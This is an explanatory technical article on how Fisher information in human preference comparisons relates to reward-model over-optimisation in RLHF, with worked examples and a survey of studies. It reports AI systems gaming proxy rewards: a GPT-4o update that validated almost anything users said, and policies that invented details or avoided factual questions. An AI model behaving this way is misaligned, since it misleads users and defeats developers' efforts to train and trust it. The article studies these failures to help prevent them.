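# Fisher information in preference data and the over-optimisation of reward models

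## Reward models, human comparisons and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down what makes an answer good but most people can tell which of two answers they like better. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions, ask people to choose between pairs of its responses, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly under the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. RLHF dominates the stage of post-training concerned with style and subtle preferences. Post-training also includes instruction tuning and a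 newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Developers fit a reward model to a limited number of comparisons, so it is only an estimate. Optimising a language model for the reward model's score improves its responses at first, but if the optimisation goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that would validate almost anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training had used a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the offline tests had looked good.

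Comparisons determine some parts of a reward model better than others. Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, measures how well they determine each part. If over-optimisation happened mainly in the poorly determined parts, developers could identify the risk before training the language model and collect new comparisons where they were most needed.

### Learning a reward from pairs

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it gives

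P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.73. A difference of 3 would raise that probability to 0.95, and a difference of 0 would make it 0.5.

Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, not the overall level. This is the simplest example of something comparisons cannot determine, and it is harmless. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the language model produced by the optimisation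 described below.

Training minimises the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Minimising the average loss over all comparisons is equivalent to maximising the preference likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the whole set of observed choices. Each comparison contributes a gradient that moves the reward difference towards the observed choice. The size of this gradient is one minus the probability the model gave to that choice, which is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B. A choice that the model predicted with near certainty therefore barely changes the parameters.

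To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output. The body of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of features, φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The difference in reward between responses A and B is therefore the same weighted sum applied to the difference features, φ(x, A) − φ(x, B). If the body stays fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. In practice developers usually train the body too, so the features change during training.

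Human comparisons are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group nearly as often, about 70 per cent of the time. The labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine supplied 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, so the number of pairs can overstate how much information a dataset contains. When the InstructGPT team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

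### Optimising against the reward

The language model that developers are optimising is called the policy, written π(y | x) for the probability it gives to response y. They want high reward without letting the policy stray too far from the reference policy π_ref, usually the instruction-tuned model they began with. The standard objective is to maximise

(average reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

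Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient τ sets the price of departure. This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 2 and 1. With τ = 1, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. With τ = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. The formula makes no distinction between a reward difference that reflects quality and one that reflects a mistake by the reward model, so a weak penalty magnifies a one-unit error just as much.

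Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. They often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Best-of-n is a cruder method that needs no further training of the policy. It samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Researchers usually calculate its divergence from the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 (using natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. If only two responses are possible and both are equally likely, the true divergence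 never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true divergence when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain a repeat.

### The gold-model experiment

In October 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the first systematic measurement of over-optimisation. Cost had been the obstacle, because tracing how quality changes during optimisation takes a very large number of human judgements. They replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of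 those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies alone and tracked the gold score throughout.

The proxy reward went on rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, they fitted the gold reward R with two curves:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the effect that eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α / 2β. The reinforcement-learning curve turns downward more slowly, peaking at d = exp(α/β − 1), and it cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

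Larger proxy reward models did better, and the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size and only β shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and reduced the decline.

More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold labels hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Extra training steps could not make up for the shortage of distinct comparisons.

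A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend on their training settings, though it fits a limitation of KL that they discuss. A policy can diverge a lot through changes that affect neither reward, or change its behaviour a great deal with little divergence, and KL does not measure the direction of the change.

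One of their examples shows detail that the average scores hide. The prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is evidently fallible too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want, which in real use adds to the gap they measured.

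Gao and colleagues expected the gold reward to fall mostly because, as optimisation proceeds, the policy's responses leave the range on which the proxy was trained, and the link between proxy and gold reward weakens there. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This was their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately. Noise alone would not make the gold reward fall, at least under simple assumptions. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for high gold reward and for high noise, so the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy and never falls.

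### Later uses of the design

The gold-and-proxy arrangement has become a standard test bed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt it with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward. In some runs they also flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 stand in for gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures, every 50 steps, how often proxy and gold agree on pairs of the policy's current responses.

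There was no scaling law for the amount of comparison data until September 2026. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest attainable gold reward grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent. For their smallest proxies, a plain log M fits about equally well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. They tested best-of-n and exponential tilting over a fixed pool of samples, and left policy training for later work.

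Gold reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning against two proxies of matched accuracy and found such a plateau, with 41 to 66 per cent of the proxy's gain unsupported by quality. The failures depended on the proxy. Policies trained against a proxy that rewarded confident specifics invented details about nonexistent things in at least 97 per cent of probes, while those trained against one that rewarded displays of diligence avoided factual questions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a written list of marking criteria as the reward and found the older pattern, in which gold reward peaks and then falls. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

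### What the comparisons determine

For a model with thousands of features, Fisher information is a more precise way to describe what is "outside the training range". Data are informative about a parameter when a small change in the parameter would noticeably change the probability of those data.

A coin with an unknown chance of heads is tossed ten times and gives five heads. That sequence is 82 per cent as probable with a 0.6 chance of heads as with a 0.5 chance, so ten tosses hardly separate the two values. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, the figure falls to 13 per cent, and 0.6 starts to look doubtful. Fisher information measures this sensitivity as the expected curvature of the log-probability of the data as the parameter changes. It adds up over independent observations, so 100 tosses carry ten times as much information as ten. Rereading the same ten results adds none, which is consistent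 with what Gao and colleagues saw when they reused 2,000 comparisons.

Suppose there is a second coin that nobody has tossed. Every value of its chance of heads fits the record equally well, so the record holds no information about it, however many times someone tosses the first coin. A reward model can have parameters like this. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, the weight on length would cancel out of every reward difference, and any value would fit people's choices equally well. A policy under optimisation could still write longer answers, and that arbitrary weight would then affect their scores. With many parameters, the information is a matrix, F. For comparisons, F is a sum of terms p(1 − p) g gᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of a choice and g is the gradient of the reward difference.

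Some recent work describes over-optimisation in nearly these terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents reward hacking as optimisation that queries the proxy in regions "not well constrained by preference data". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that optimisation drives policies into the proxy's "null space". This idea is slightly different because it concerns what the proxy fails to measure rather than what the data leave undetermined.

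The length example of Gao and colleagues fits less well. Longer answers did win the comparisons, so the data could determine the weight on length precisely and the proxy could still be wrong about very long answers. Their experiment cannot show whether, when gold reward falls, the policy has moved in directions that the comparisons barely determine or in directions that they determine well but wrongly. They varied the number of comparisons but not which features the comparisons tested, and they computed no Fisher matrix.

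## What the Fisher information of a preference likelihood measures

Once developers have fitted a reward model, they can compute F from the pairs of responses that people compared and the probability the model gives to each choice. The calculation starts from a single comparison.

### From one comparison to a matrix

Write Δ for the reward difference r(x, A) − r(x, B), p for the logistic function of Δ, and c for the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. The log-likelihood of that outcome is

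c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to Δ is c − p. If g is the gradient of Δ in the reward parameters, the chain rule gives

score = (c − p) g.

"Score" is the statisticians' name for the gradient of the log-likelihood. If the model is right, c equals 1 with probability p, so the score averages zero. It still varies from one outcome to the next, and Fisher information is its variance:

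E[(c − p)²] g gᵀ = p(1 − p) g gᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and g gᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is g_i times g_j.

Curvature leads to the same matrix. Differentiating the score once more and changing the sign gives

p(1 − p) g gᵀ − (c − p) ∇²Δ,

where ∇²Δ holds the second derivatives of the reward difference. Since c − p averages zero, the last term vanishes in expectation and only the variance of the score remains.

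With a linear head on fixed features, Δ is θᵀd, where θ is the vector of weights and d holds the difference features. The gradient g is then simply d, and ∇²Δ is zero. The curvature equals p(1 − p) d dᵀ whichever response the person chose. Adding up independent comparisons gives the form that Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use to decide which pairs are worth labelling:

F = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ.

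In a network with all its layers in play, g replaces d, and the matrix becomes so large that researchers have to approximate it.

The information about a direction v in weight space is vᵀFv, which is the sum of p(1 − p)(v·d)² over the comparisons. If the weights change by a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predicted choices, summed over the dataset, is about ½ δᵀFδ. The data therefore constrain a direction only weakly when vᵀFv is small, because the weights can move along it while the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Each eigenvalue of F is the information about the direction of its eigenvector, so ordering the eigenvectors by eigenvalue ranks those directions from best to worst determined.

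A single comparison gives information only about the direction of its feature difference. With 2,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, F has rank at most 2,000, so the comparisons give no information about at least 2,096 independent directions.

### From information to uncertainty

If the comparisons are many and independent, and people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the fitted weights are approximately Gaussian around the true weights, with covariance F⁻¹. Shen and colleagues take this result from the standard theory of generalised linear models. No unbiased estimator of the weights has a smaller variance.

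A policy responds to differences in reward, so the useful quantity is the uncertainty of a difference. If two responses differ by u in their features, the predicted reward difference is θᵀu and its variance is

uᵀF⁻¹u.

The same formula applies to a whole policy. Let u be the average features of the optimised policy's responses minus those of the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. Then θᵀu is the gain in proxy reward, and the square root of uᵀF⁻¹u is the uncertainty in that gain.

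If F has directions with no information, it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to assume in advance that the weights are probably not huge, by giving each a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Training then adds a ridge penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the negative log-likelihood, and the curvature becomes

H = F + λI,

where I is the identity matrix. The Laplace approximation treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian centred on the fitted ones with covariance H⁻¹. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to attach uncertainty to reward models, includes this as its "Bayesian linear head". In a direction that no comparison tests, the variance is exactly 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 the standard deviation there is 10, and with λ = 1 it is 1. Neither number comes from the data. A large reward uncertainty in an untested direction is a consequence of the developer's choice of λ, though the ranking of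 tested above untested directions is not.

F⁻¹ also gives the right variance only if the comparisons are independent. Entering every comparison twice doubles F and halves the apparent variance without adding information. Statisticians guard against this with the "sandwich" formula, C⁻¹VC⁻¹, where C is the curvature and V is the actual variance of the summed score. Duplicating the data doubles C and quadruples V, so the estimated variance doesn't change. Rankings split into pairs have a milder form of the same problem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that fitting the pairs separately still converges on the true weights, but with a larger asymptotic variance than fitting each ranking as a whole.

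Most of the classical theory concerns a fixed list of items, such as chess players. A reward model must score responses that did not exist when people made the comparisons, and developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones. Liu, Shi and Sun regard valid inference under those conditions as a largely open problem. F⁻¹ is probably more reliable for comparing uncertainty between directions than for measuring it in absolute terms.

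### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and length. People compare 1,000 pairs of responses that differ by 1 in accuracy but only by 0.1 in length, perhaps because someone matched the pairs for length. Which response is longer is unrelated to which is more accurate, so the terms in the off-diagonal entries of F cancel. With p(1 − p) at about 0.2, the information is 1,000 × 0.2 × 1² = 200 for the accuracy weight and 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 2 for the length weight. The corresponding standard deviations are 1/√200, or about 0.07, and 1/√2, or about 0.71.

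Now let a policy optimise the fitted reward and move by 2 in accuracy and 5 in length.

| | Accuracy | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shift | 2 | 5 | |
| Fitted weight | 1 | 0.4 | |
| Proxy gain | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| True weight | 1 | −0.5 | |
| True gain | 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation of gain | 0.14 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The proxy reward rises by 4.0 while the true reward falls by 0.5. The length weight is wrong by 0.9, or 1.3 standard deviations, and errors at least that large occur about one time in five. The standard deviation of the estimated gain is 3.5, nearly as large as the proxy gain, so computing it would have warned a developer.

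Ordinary validation would not have revealed this error. On a new pair of the same kind, where the more accurate response is also the longer one, the fitted model predicts that people will choose that response with probability 0.74, while the true probability is 0.72. Averaged over many such pairs, the difference raises the log-loss by less than 0.001.

The harm depends on how far the policy can change response length. It has changed length by 50 times the difference between the two responses in any pair, and the calculation assumes that reward stays linear in length over that whole range. If the responses in each pair had differed in length as much as the policy's own samples do, the data would have determined the length weight far more precisely.

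The formula uᵀF⁻¹u also treats the shift u as fixed in advance, whereas a policy chooses its shift after the weights have been fitted. It will tend to move towards features whose weights happen to be too high. One can allow for this with a bound that covers every possible shift at once:

|error in gain| ≤ √(uᵀF⁻¹u) × √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀF(θ̂ − θ*)),

where θ̂ is the fitted weight vector and θ* the true one. The right-hand factor is typically about √d for d features, which is 64 for a head with 4,096. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with d in the same way. Multiplying every standard deviation by 64 would be absurdly cautious for most shifts, and multiplying by 2 may be too lax for the shift that an optimiser finds. The theory leaves a wide gap between the two.

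Whether an eigenvalue of F is small depends on the scale of the features, which in a neural network is largely arbitrary. If length is measured in units ten times smaller, the pairs differ by 1 instead of 0.1, the fitted weight becomes 0.04, and the information rises from 2 to 200, so length no longer looks weakly constrained. But the policy's shift also becomes 50, and the variance is 50²/200 = 12.5, the same as before. The uncertainty of a reward difference does not depend on the features' scale, except through the ridge term. Anyone who divides a policy's drift among Fisher eigenvectors therefore has to justify the scaling first.

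### Directions with no information

If the compared responses never differ in a feature, that feature's entry in F is 0. In the worked example, the length entry would have been 0 instead of 2 if the two responses in every pair had been the same length.

Two features can also vary together, so that the comparisons cannot separate their effects. Suppose the longer response in each pair always has more bullet points, in fixed proportion to the extra length. With the features suitably scaled, the data then determine only the sum of their weights, not how it is divided between them. Weights for length and bullet points of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all predict the same choices. But a policy that adds bullet points without adding length will gain 0, 1 or −2 in predicted reward per unit, depending on which weights training reached. Counting how often each feature varies would miss this, which is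 why a matrix is used.

A different kind of null direction does no harm. In the original Bradley–Terry model, each item has its own score and there are no features. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives F for this model. The off-diagonal entry for items i and j is minus the number of times they were compared, multiplied by p(1 − p) and divided by the total number of comparisons. Each diagonal entry makes its row sum to zero. F therefore has no information in the direction that adds the same amount to every score, and *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that this means the matrix is not positive definite. If the items fall into groups that are never compared with each other, each group's scores can be shifted separately without changing the likelihood.

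Reward modelling usually has this structure, because people almost always compare responses to the same prompt. Each prompt's responses form a separate group, and the group's free shift depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such a shift is harmless, because it changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimised policy.

A zero eigenvalue is a danger sign only if a policy can change the corresponding feature while answering the same prompt. For example, a policy can change the length of its response but not the topic of the question. The formula uᵀF⁻¹u accounts for this as long as u is a difference between responses to the same prompts, because the harmless directions then cancel out of u.

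Some methods skip the subtraction. *RewardUQ* computes the uncertainty of a single response as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's raw features. If one feature equals 1 for every response, comparisons provide no information about its weight, and with λ = 0.01 it adds 100 to every variance. A response whose reward relative to the reference has a standard deviation of 3.5 then gets an uncertainty of 10.6, while an ordinary response gets 10.0, so the difference between them is almost hidden. To put bounds on a preference, *RewardUQ* combines the upper bound for one response with the lower bound for the other, which counts the shared uncertainty twice when it should cancel. For ensembles of reward models, the same study does guard against arbitrary shifts in the overall reward level by adding a training term that keeps rewards centred on zero. Without this term, the members could disagree about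 that level and produce large but meaningless standard deviations.

Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the weights sum to zero and have bounded norm. The sum-to-zero condition fixes the level of the scores when each item has its own weight, but it does not help estimate the weight of a length feature when no pair differs in length.

### Near-unanimous choices

The other factor in F is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.20 when the rewards differ by 1, 0.045 when they differ by 3 and 0.0025 when they differ by 6. Comparisons add almost nothing to F when the model is nearly certain which response will be preferred. Shen and colleagues compare them to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, which reveals little about how good either player is. The same factor also appears beyond linear heads. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient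 Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which updates part of a neural reward model after each comparison, derives p(1 − p) as a weight on the difference between the two responses' reward gradients.

Fisher information can be low even when we know a good deal about what people prefer. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of responses that differ by 1 in a single feature, and they choose the response with more of it every time. The likelihood keeps rising as the feature's weight grows, so without regularisation no finite weight fits best. Light regularisation might stop the weight at 6. Then p is 0.9975, F is about 0.25, and the weight's standard deviation is about 2, so a conventional 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 2 to 10.

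The likelihood itself supports a quite different range of weights. A weight of 2.1, at the bottom of that interval, would produce 100 unanimous choices only about once in 100,000 datasets. The usual 95 per cent likelihood-ratio cut-off rules out every weight below about 3.9. (A more direct calculation, which finds the weight that would give a unanimous result one time in twenty, puts the limit at 3.5.) Weights of 10, 20 and 100 all fit very well, and the data exclude none of them. The Laplace approximation replaces this lopsided range with a symmetrical one, which includes low weights that fit the data poorly and excludes high weights that fit well.

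If 95 choices out of 100 are in favour, the fitted weight is 2.9 without any regularisation, F is 4.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46. The five dissenting votes make the weight look four times as precise as it does when the vote is unanimous. They do help to estimate its size. But a unanimous vote is stronger evidence about whether more of the feature is better or worse, even though its F is lower.

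For over-optimisation, the sign of a weight often matters most. In the worked example, the policy failed because the length weight was positive in the model and negative in reality. The 100 unanimous pairs practically rule out such a reversal, at least within the range people compared, but the eigenvalue is small in both cases. Researchers who find a policy drifting along low-information directions therefore need to check which case applies, which they can do easily by comparing F with the same sum without its p(1 − p) factors.

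Overfitting can also make comparisons look uninformative, even when people do not agree on them. When a linear head has more features than comparisons, and the difference features are linearly independent, some set of weights predicts every label correctly, including the mistaken ones. Without regularisation or early stopping, training then pushes the weights towards infinity and p(1 − p) towards zero for every pair. In practice, researchers compute F from the fitted probabilities because they do not know the true ones, so an overconfident model makes its training data look less informative than they are.

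### Even splits that carry little

By the formula, pairs on which people divide evenly are the most informative. That holds only if the division reflects closely matched rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who may simply fail to notice what distinguishes two responses, and replaces the usual choice probability with the logistic function of

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward difference the rater would perceive after full consideration, β measures how much attention the rater gives it, and η is a bias towards one response, for instance because it comes first. When η and β are known, the Fisher information about Δ in one label is β²p(1 − p). Attention of 0.1 cuts it to at most a hundredth of the usual maximum. To decide whether the true difference is +1 or −1 with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, Xing's lower bound requires at least 325 labels at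 that level of attention, against 4 when β is 1.

A standard reward model assumes that β is 1 for every comparison. If the labels split evenly over a subtle factual error, the fitted model will give the error a weight near zero, and F will be large because p is close to a half. With enough such pairs, the near-zero weight will look precisely estimated. If β is unknown, repeating the comparison does not help, because the information matrix for Δ and β together has rank one and the labels determine only their product.

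It is harder to say whether this happens on a large scale. If attention varies between comparisons, preferences can form cycles, which no single reward can reproduce. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Cycles accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in preferences, against an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations with no true cycles. The misfit was small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could have caused it without any lapse of attention. Still, it shows that the Bradley–Terry assumption behind F is only approximately true of real votes.

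### Which matrix a study uses

Many papers that discuss information, coverage or uncertainty compute something other than F. The alternatives are easier to compute, and they agree with F in some situations and contradict it in others.

| Matrix | Feature that never differs within a pair | Near-unanimous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted difference features (F) | No information | Little information, even if the sign is clear |
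| Unweighted difference features | No coverage | Good coverage, even if the size is unknown |
| Raw embeddings of compared responses | Can look well covered | Good coverage |
| Covariance of reference-policy responses | Can look well covered | Unaffected by the choices |

The unweighted matrix is the sum of d dᵀ without the weights p(1 − p). Shen and colleagues point out that, up to a factor of the noise variance, it would be the Fisher information if people gave numerical ratings of the difference with Gaussian noise instead of just choosing. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work by Das and colleagues in using the unweighted matrix, because it is easier to update. The weights change whenever the reward model does, so the whole weighted sum has to be recomputed, whereas the unweighted sum only needs a new term for each new comparison.

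The effect of the substitution depends on how large the reward differences get. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds a quarter, the unweighted matrix always understates the standard deviation by a factor of at least two. A constant factor doesn't change the ranking of directions. If no reward difference in the data exceeds 3, p(1 − p) stays between 0.045 and 0.25, and the two matrices agree to within a factor of about 5.5 after rescaling. If differences reach 6, that factor grows to 100. Zhu and colleagues state their error bound in terms of the unweighted matrix and assume bounded features and weights, which keeps p(1 − p) away from zero. In the example with 100 unanimous pairs, the unweighted matrix gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for the weight of 6, or 0.2 after doubling. Both figures overstate how precisely the data determine the size of the weight, though they fairly reflect how well the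 feature was tested.

Raw embeddings are a more drastic change. For a pair with features a and b,

(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ − abᵀ − baᵀ.

A matrix built from raw embeddings keeps the first two terms and drops the cross terms, which cancel whatever the responses share. Two responses that both have length 10 add 200 to the length entry of the raw matrix and nothing to the matrix of differences. After a thousand such pairs, length looks well covered in the raw matrix, even though none of the comparisons shows how length affects preference.

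Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, go a step further and use the responses of the reference policy, with no comparisons involved. They penalise a response by its Mahalanobis distance from the reference responses,

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the response's representation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations of reference responses. It measures how many standard deviations away a response lies, allowing for correlations between features. They compute it inside a compressed representation that they train to discard whatever does not help to predict preferences.

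To connect the penalty with reward uncertainty, Miao and colleagues argue that the matrix of unweighted differences is about twice the corresponding matrix for reference responses. This follows from summing the expansion above over pairs, provided the two responses are independent draws from the reference policy and the features have mean zero, so that the cross terms average out. The mean-zero assumption is reasonable because their training method pushes the representation towards mean zero. The independence assumption is weaker because both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose formality has a variance of 1 from prompt to prompt, because people answer formal questions formally, but a variance of only 0.01 among responses to the same prompt. The reference variance is then 1.01, which would predict a variance of 2.02 for differences within pairs, but the actual variance is 0.02. The penalty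 would barely discourage a policy from becoming much more formal, even though the comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of formality. The preference pairs in their experiments also came from Anthropic's public datasets, in which the responses were written by models other than the reference policy.

Even without these complications, distance from the reference policy may not reflect lack of information. In the example of accuracy and length, if the reference responses have standard deviations of 1 in accuracy and 2 in length, the harmful shift of 2 in accuracy and 5 in length lies at a Mahalanobis distance of 3.2. A shift of 3.2 in accuracy alone lies at the same distance. Under F, the harmful shift has an uncertainty of 3.5, compared with 0.23 for the shift in accuracy alone. A penalty based on the reference covariance would be the same for both shifts, and adding more comparisons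 of length would not change it.

The reference covariance may still be good at detecting unusual responses. Miao and colleagues report that, across four language models, responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers by this measure. They did not see this pattern in the representations of standard reward models, so the compressed representation may contribute as much to the result as the matrix does.

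None of the four matrices measures whether people's choices were any good. This is easy to prove for F with a linear head. Reversing every label in a dataset and refitting changes the sign of all the weights, so each p becomes 1 − p. Since p(1 − p) stays the same, so does F. A reward model that has learned exactly the opposite of what people want therefore has the same Fisher information, in every direction, as one that has learned it correctly.

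## The view that optimisation exploits what comparisons leave open

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model's features capture everything people care about, the fitted weights θ̂ differ from the true weights θ* only because the number of comparisons is finite. The Fisher information F describes how large these differences are likely to be. One explanation of over-optimisation is that policies exploit these chance errors, mostly where F is small.

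### How a maximiser finds the errors

Write e for the error θ̂ − θ*. Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue f, the error has variance 1/f. The error in the predicted gain from a policy shift u is eᵀu, which would average zero if the shift did not depend on the fitted weights. Suppose instead that the policy moves in proportion to them, so that u = cθ̂ for some constant c. The average overestimate is then

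c · E[eᵀ(θ* + e)] = c · Σ 1/f,

where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues. In the example with accuracy and length, the eigenvalues were 200 and 2, so the sum is 0.005 + 0.5, and length accounts for 99 per cent of it. Nothing steers the policy towards uncertainty as such. It moves where the fitted weights are large, and in a poorly determined direction a large weight is more likely to be a mistake.

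The same thing happens when a learner picks from a list of separate options. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a poor option with very few samples can appear best by chance, even when a good option has many samples.

### The worst plausible reward

A cautious developer could ask how small the true gain might be under any weights that are still plausible. If the errors are Gaussian with covariance F⁻¹, the quantity eᵀFe has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. The true weights therefore satisfy

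(θ − θ̂)ᵀF(θ − θ̂) ≤ κ²

with 95 per cent probability if κ² is the 95th percentile of that distribution. For two features this is 5.99, so κ is 2.45. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, which extends κ/√f along each eigenvector. In the example it reaches 0.17 either side of the fitted accuracy weight and 1.7 either side of the fitted length weight.

To find the worst case for a shift u, write θ = θ̂ − F^(−1/2)z, where z is any vector of length at most κ. The gain is then θ̂ᵀu − zᵀF^(−1/2)u. It is smallest when z has length κ and points the same way as F^(−1/2)u, which gives

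worst-case gain = θ̂ᵀu − κ√(uᵀF⁻¹u).

The worst-case gain is the proxy gain minus κ standard deviations. The shift of 2 in accuracy and 5 in length has a proxy gain of 4.0 but a worst-case gain of −4.7. A shift of 2 in accuracy alone has a proxy gain of 2.0 and a worst-case gain of 1.65. When accuracy rises by 2, the worst-case gain is highest if length rises by only 0.05. AdvPO, a method for training language models, uses a worst case of this kind.

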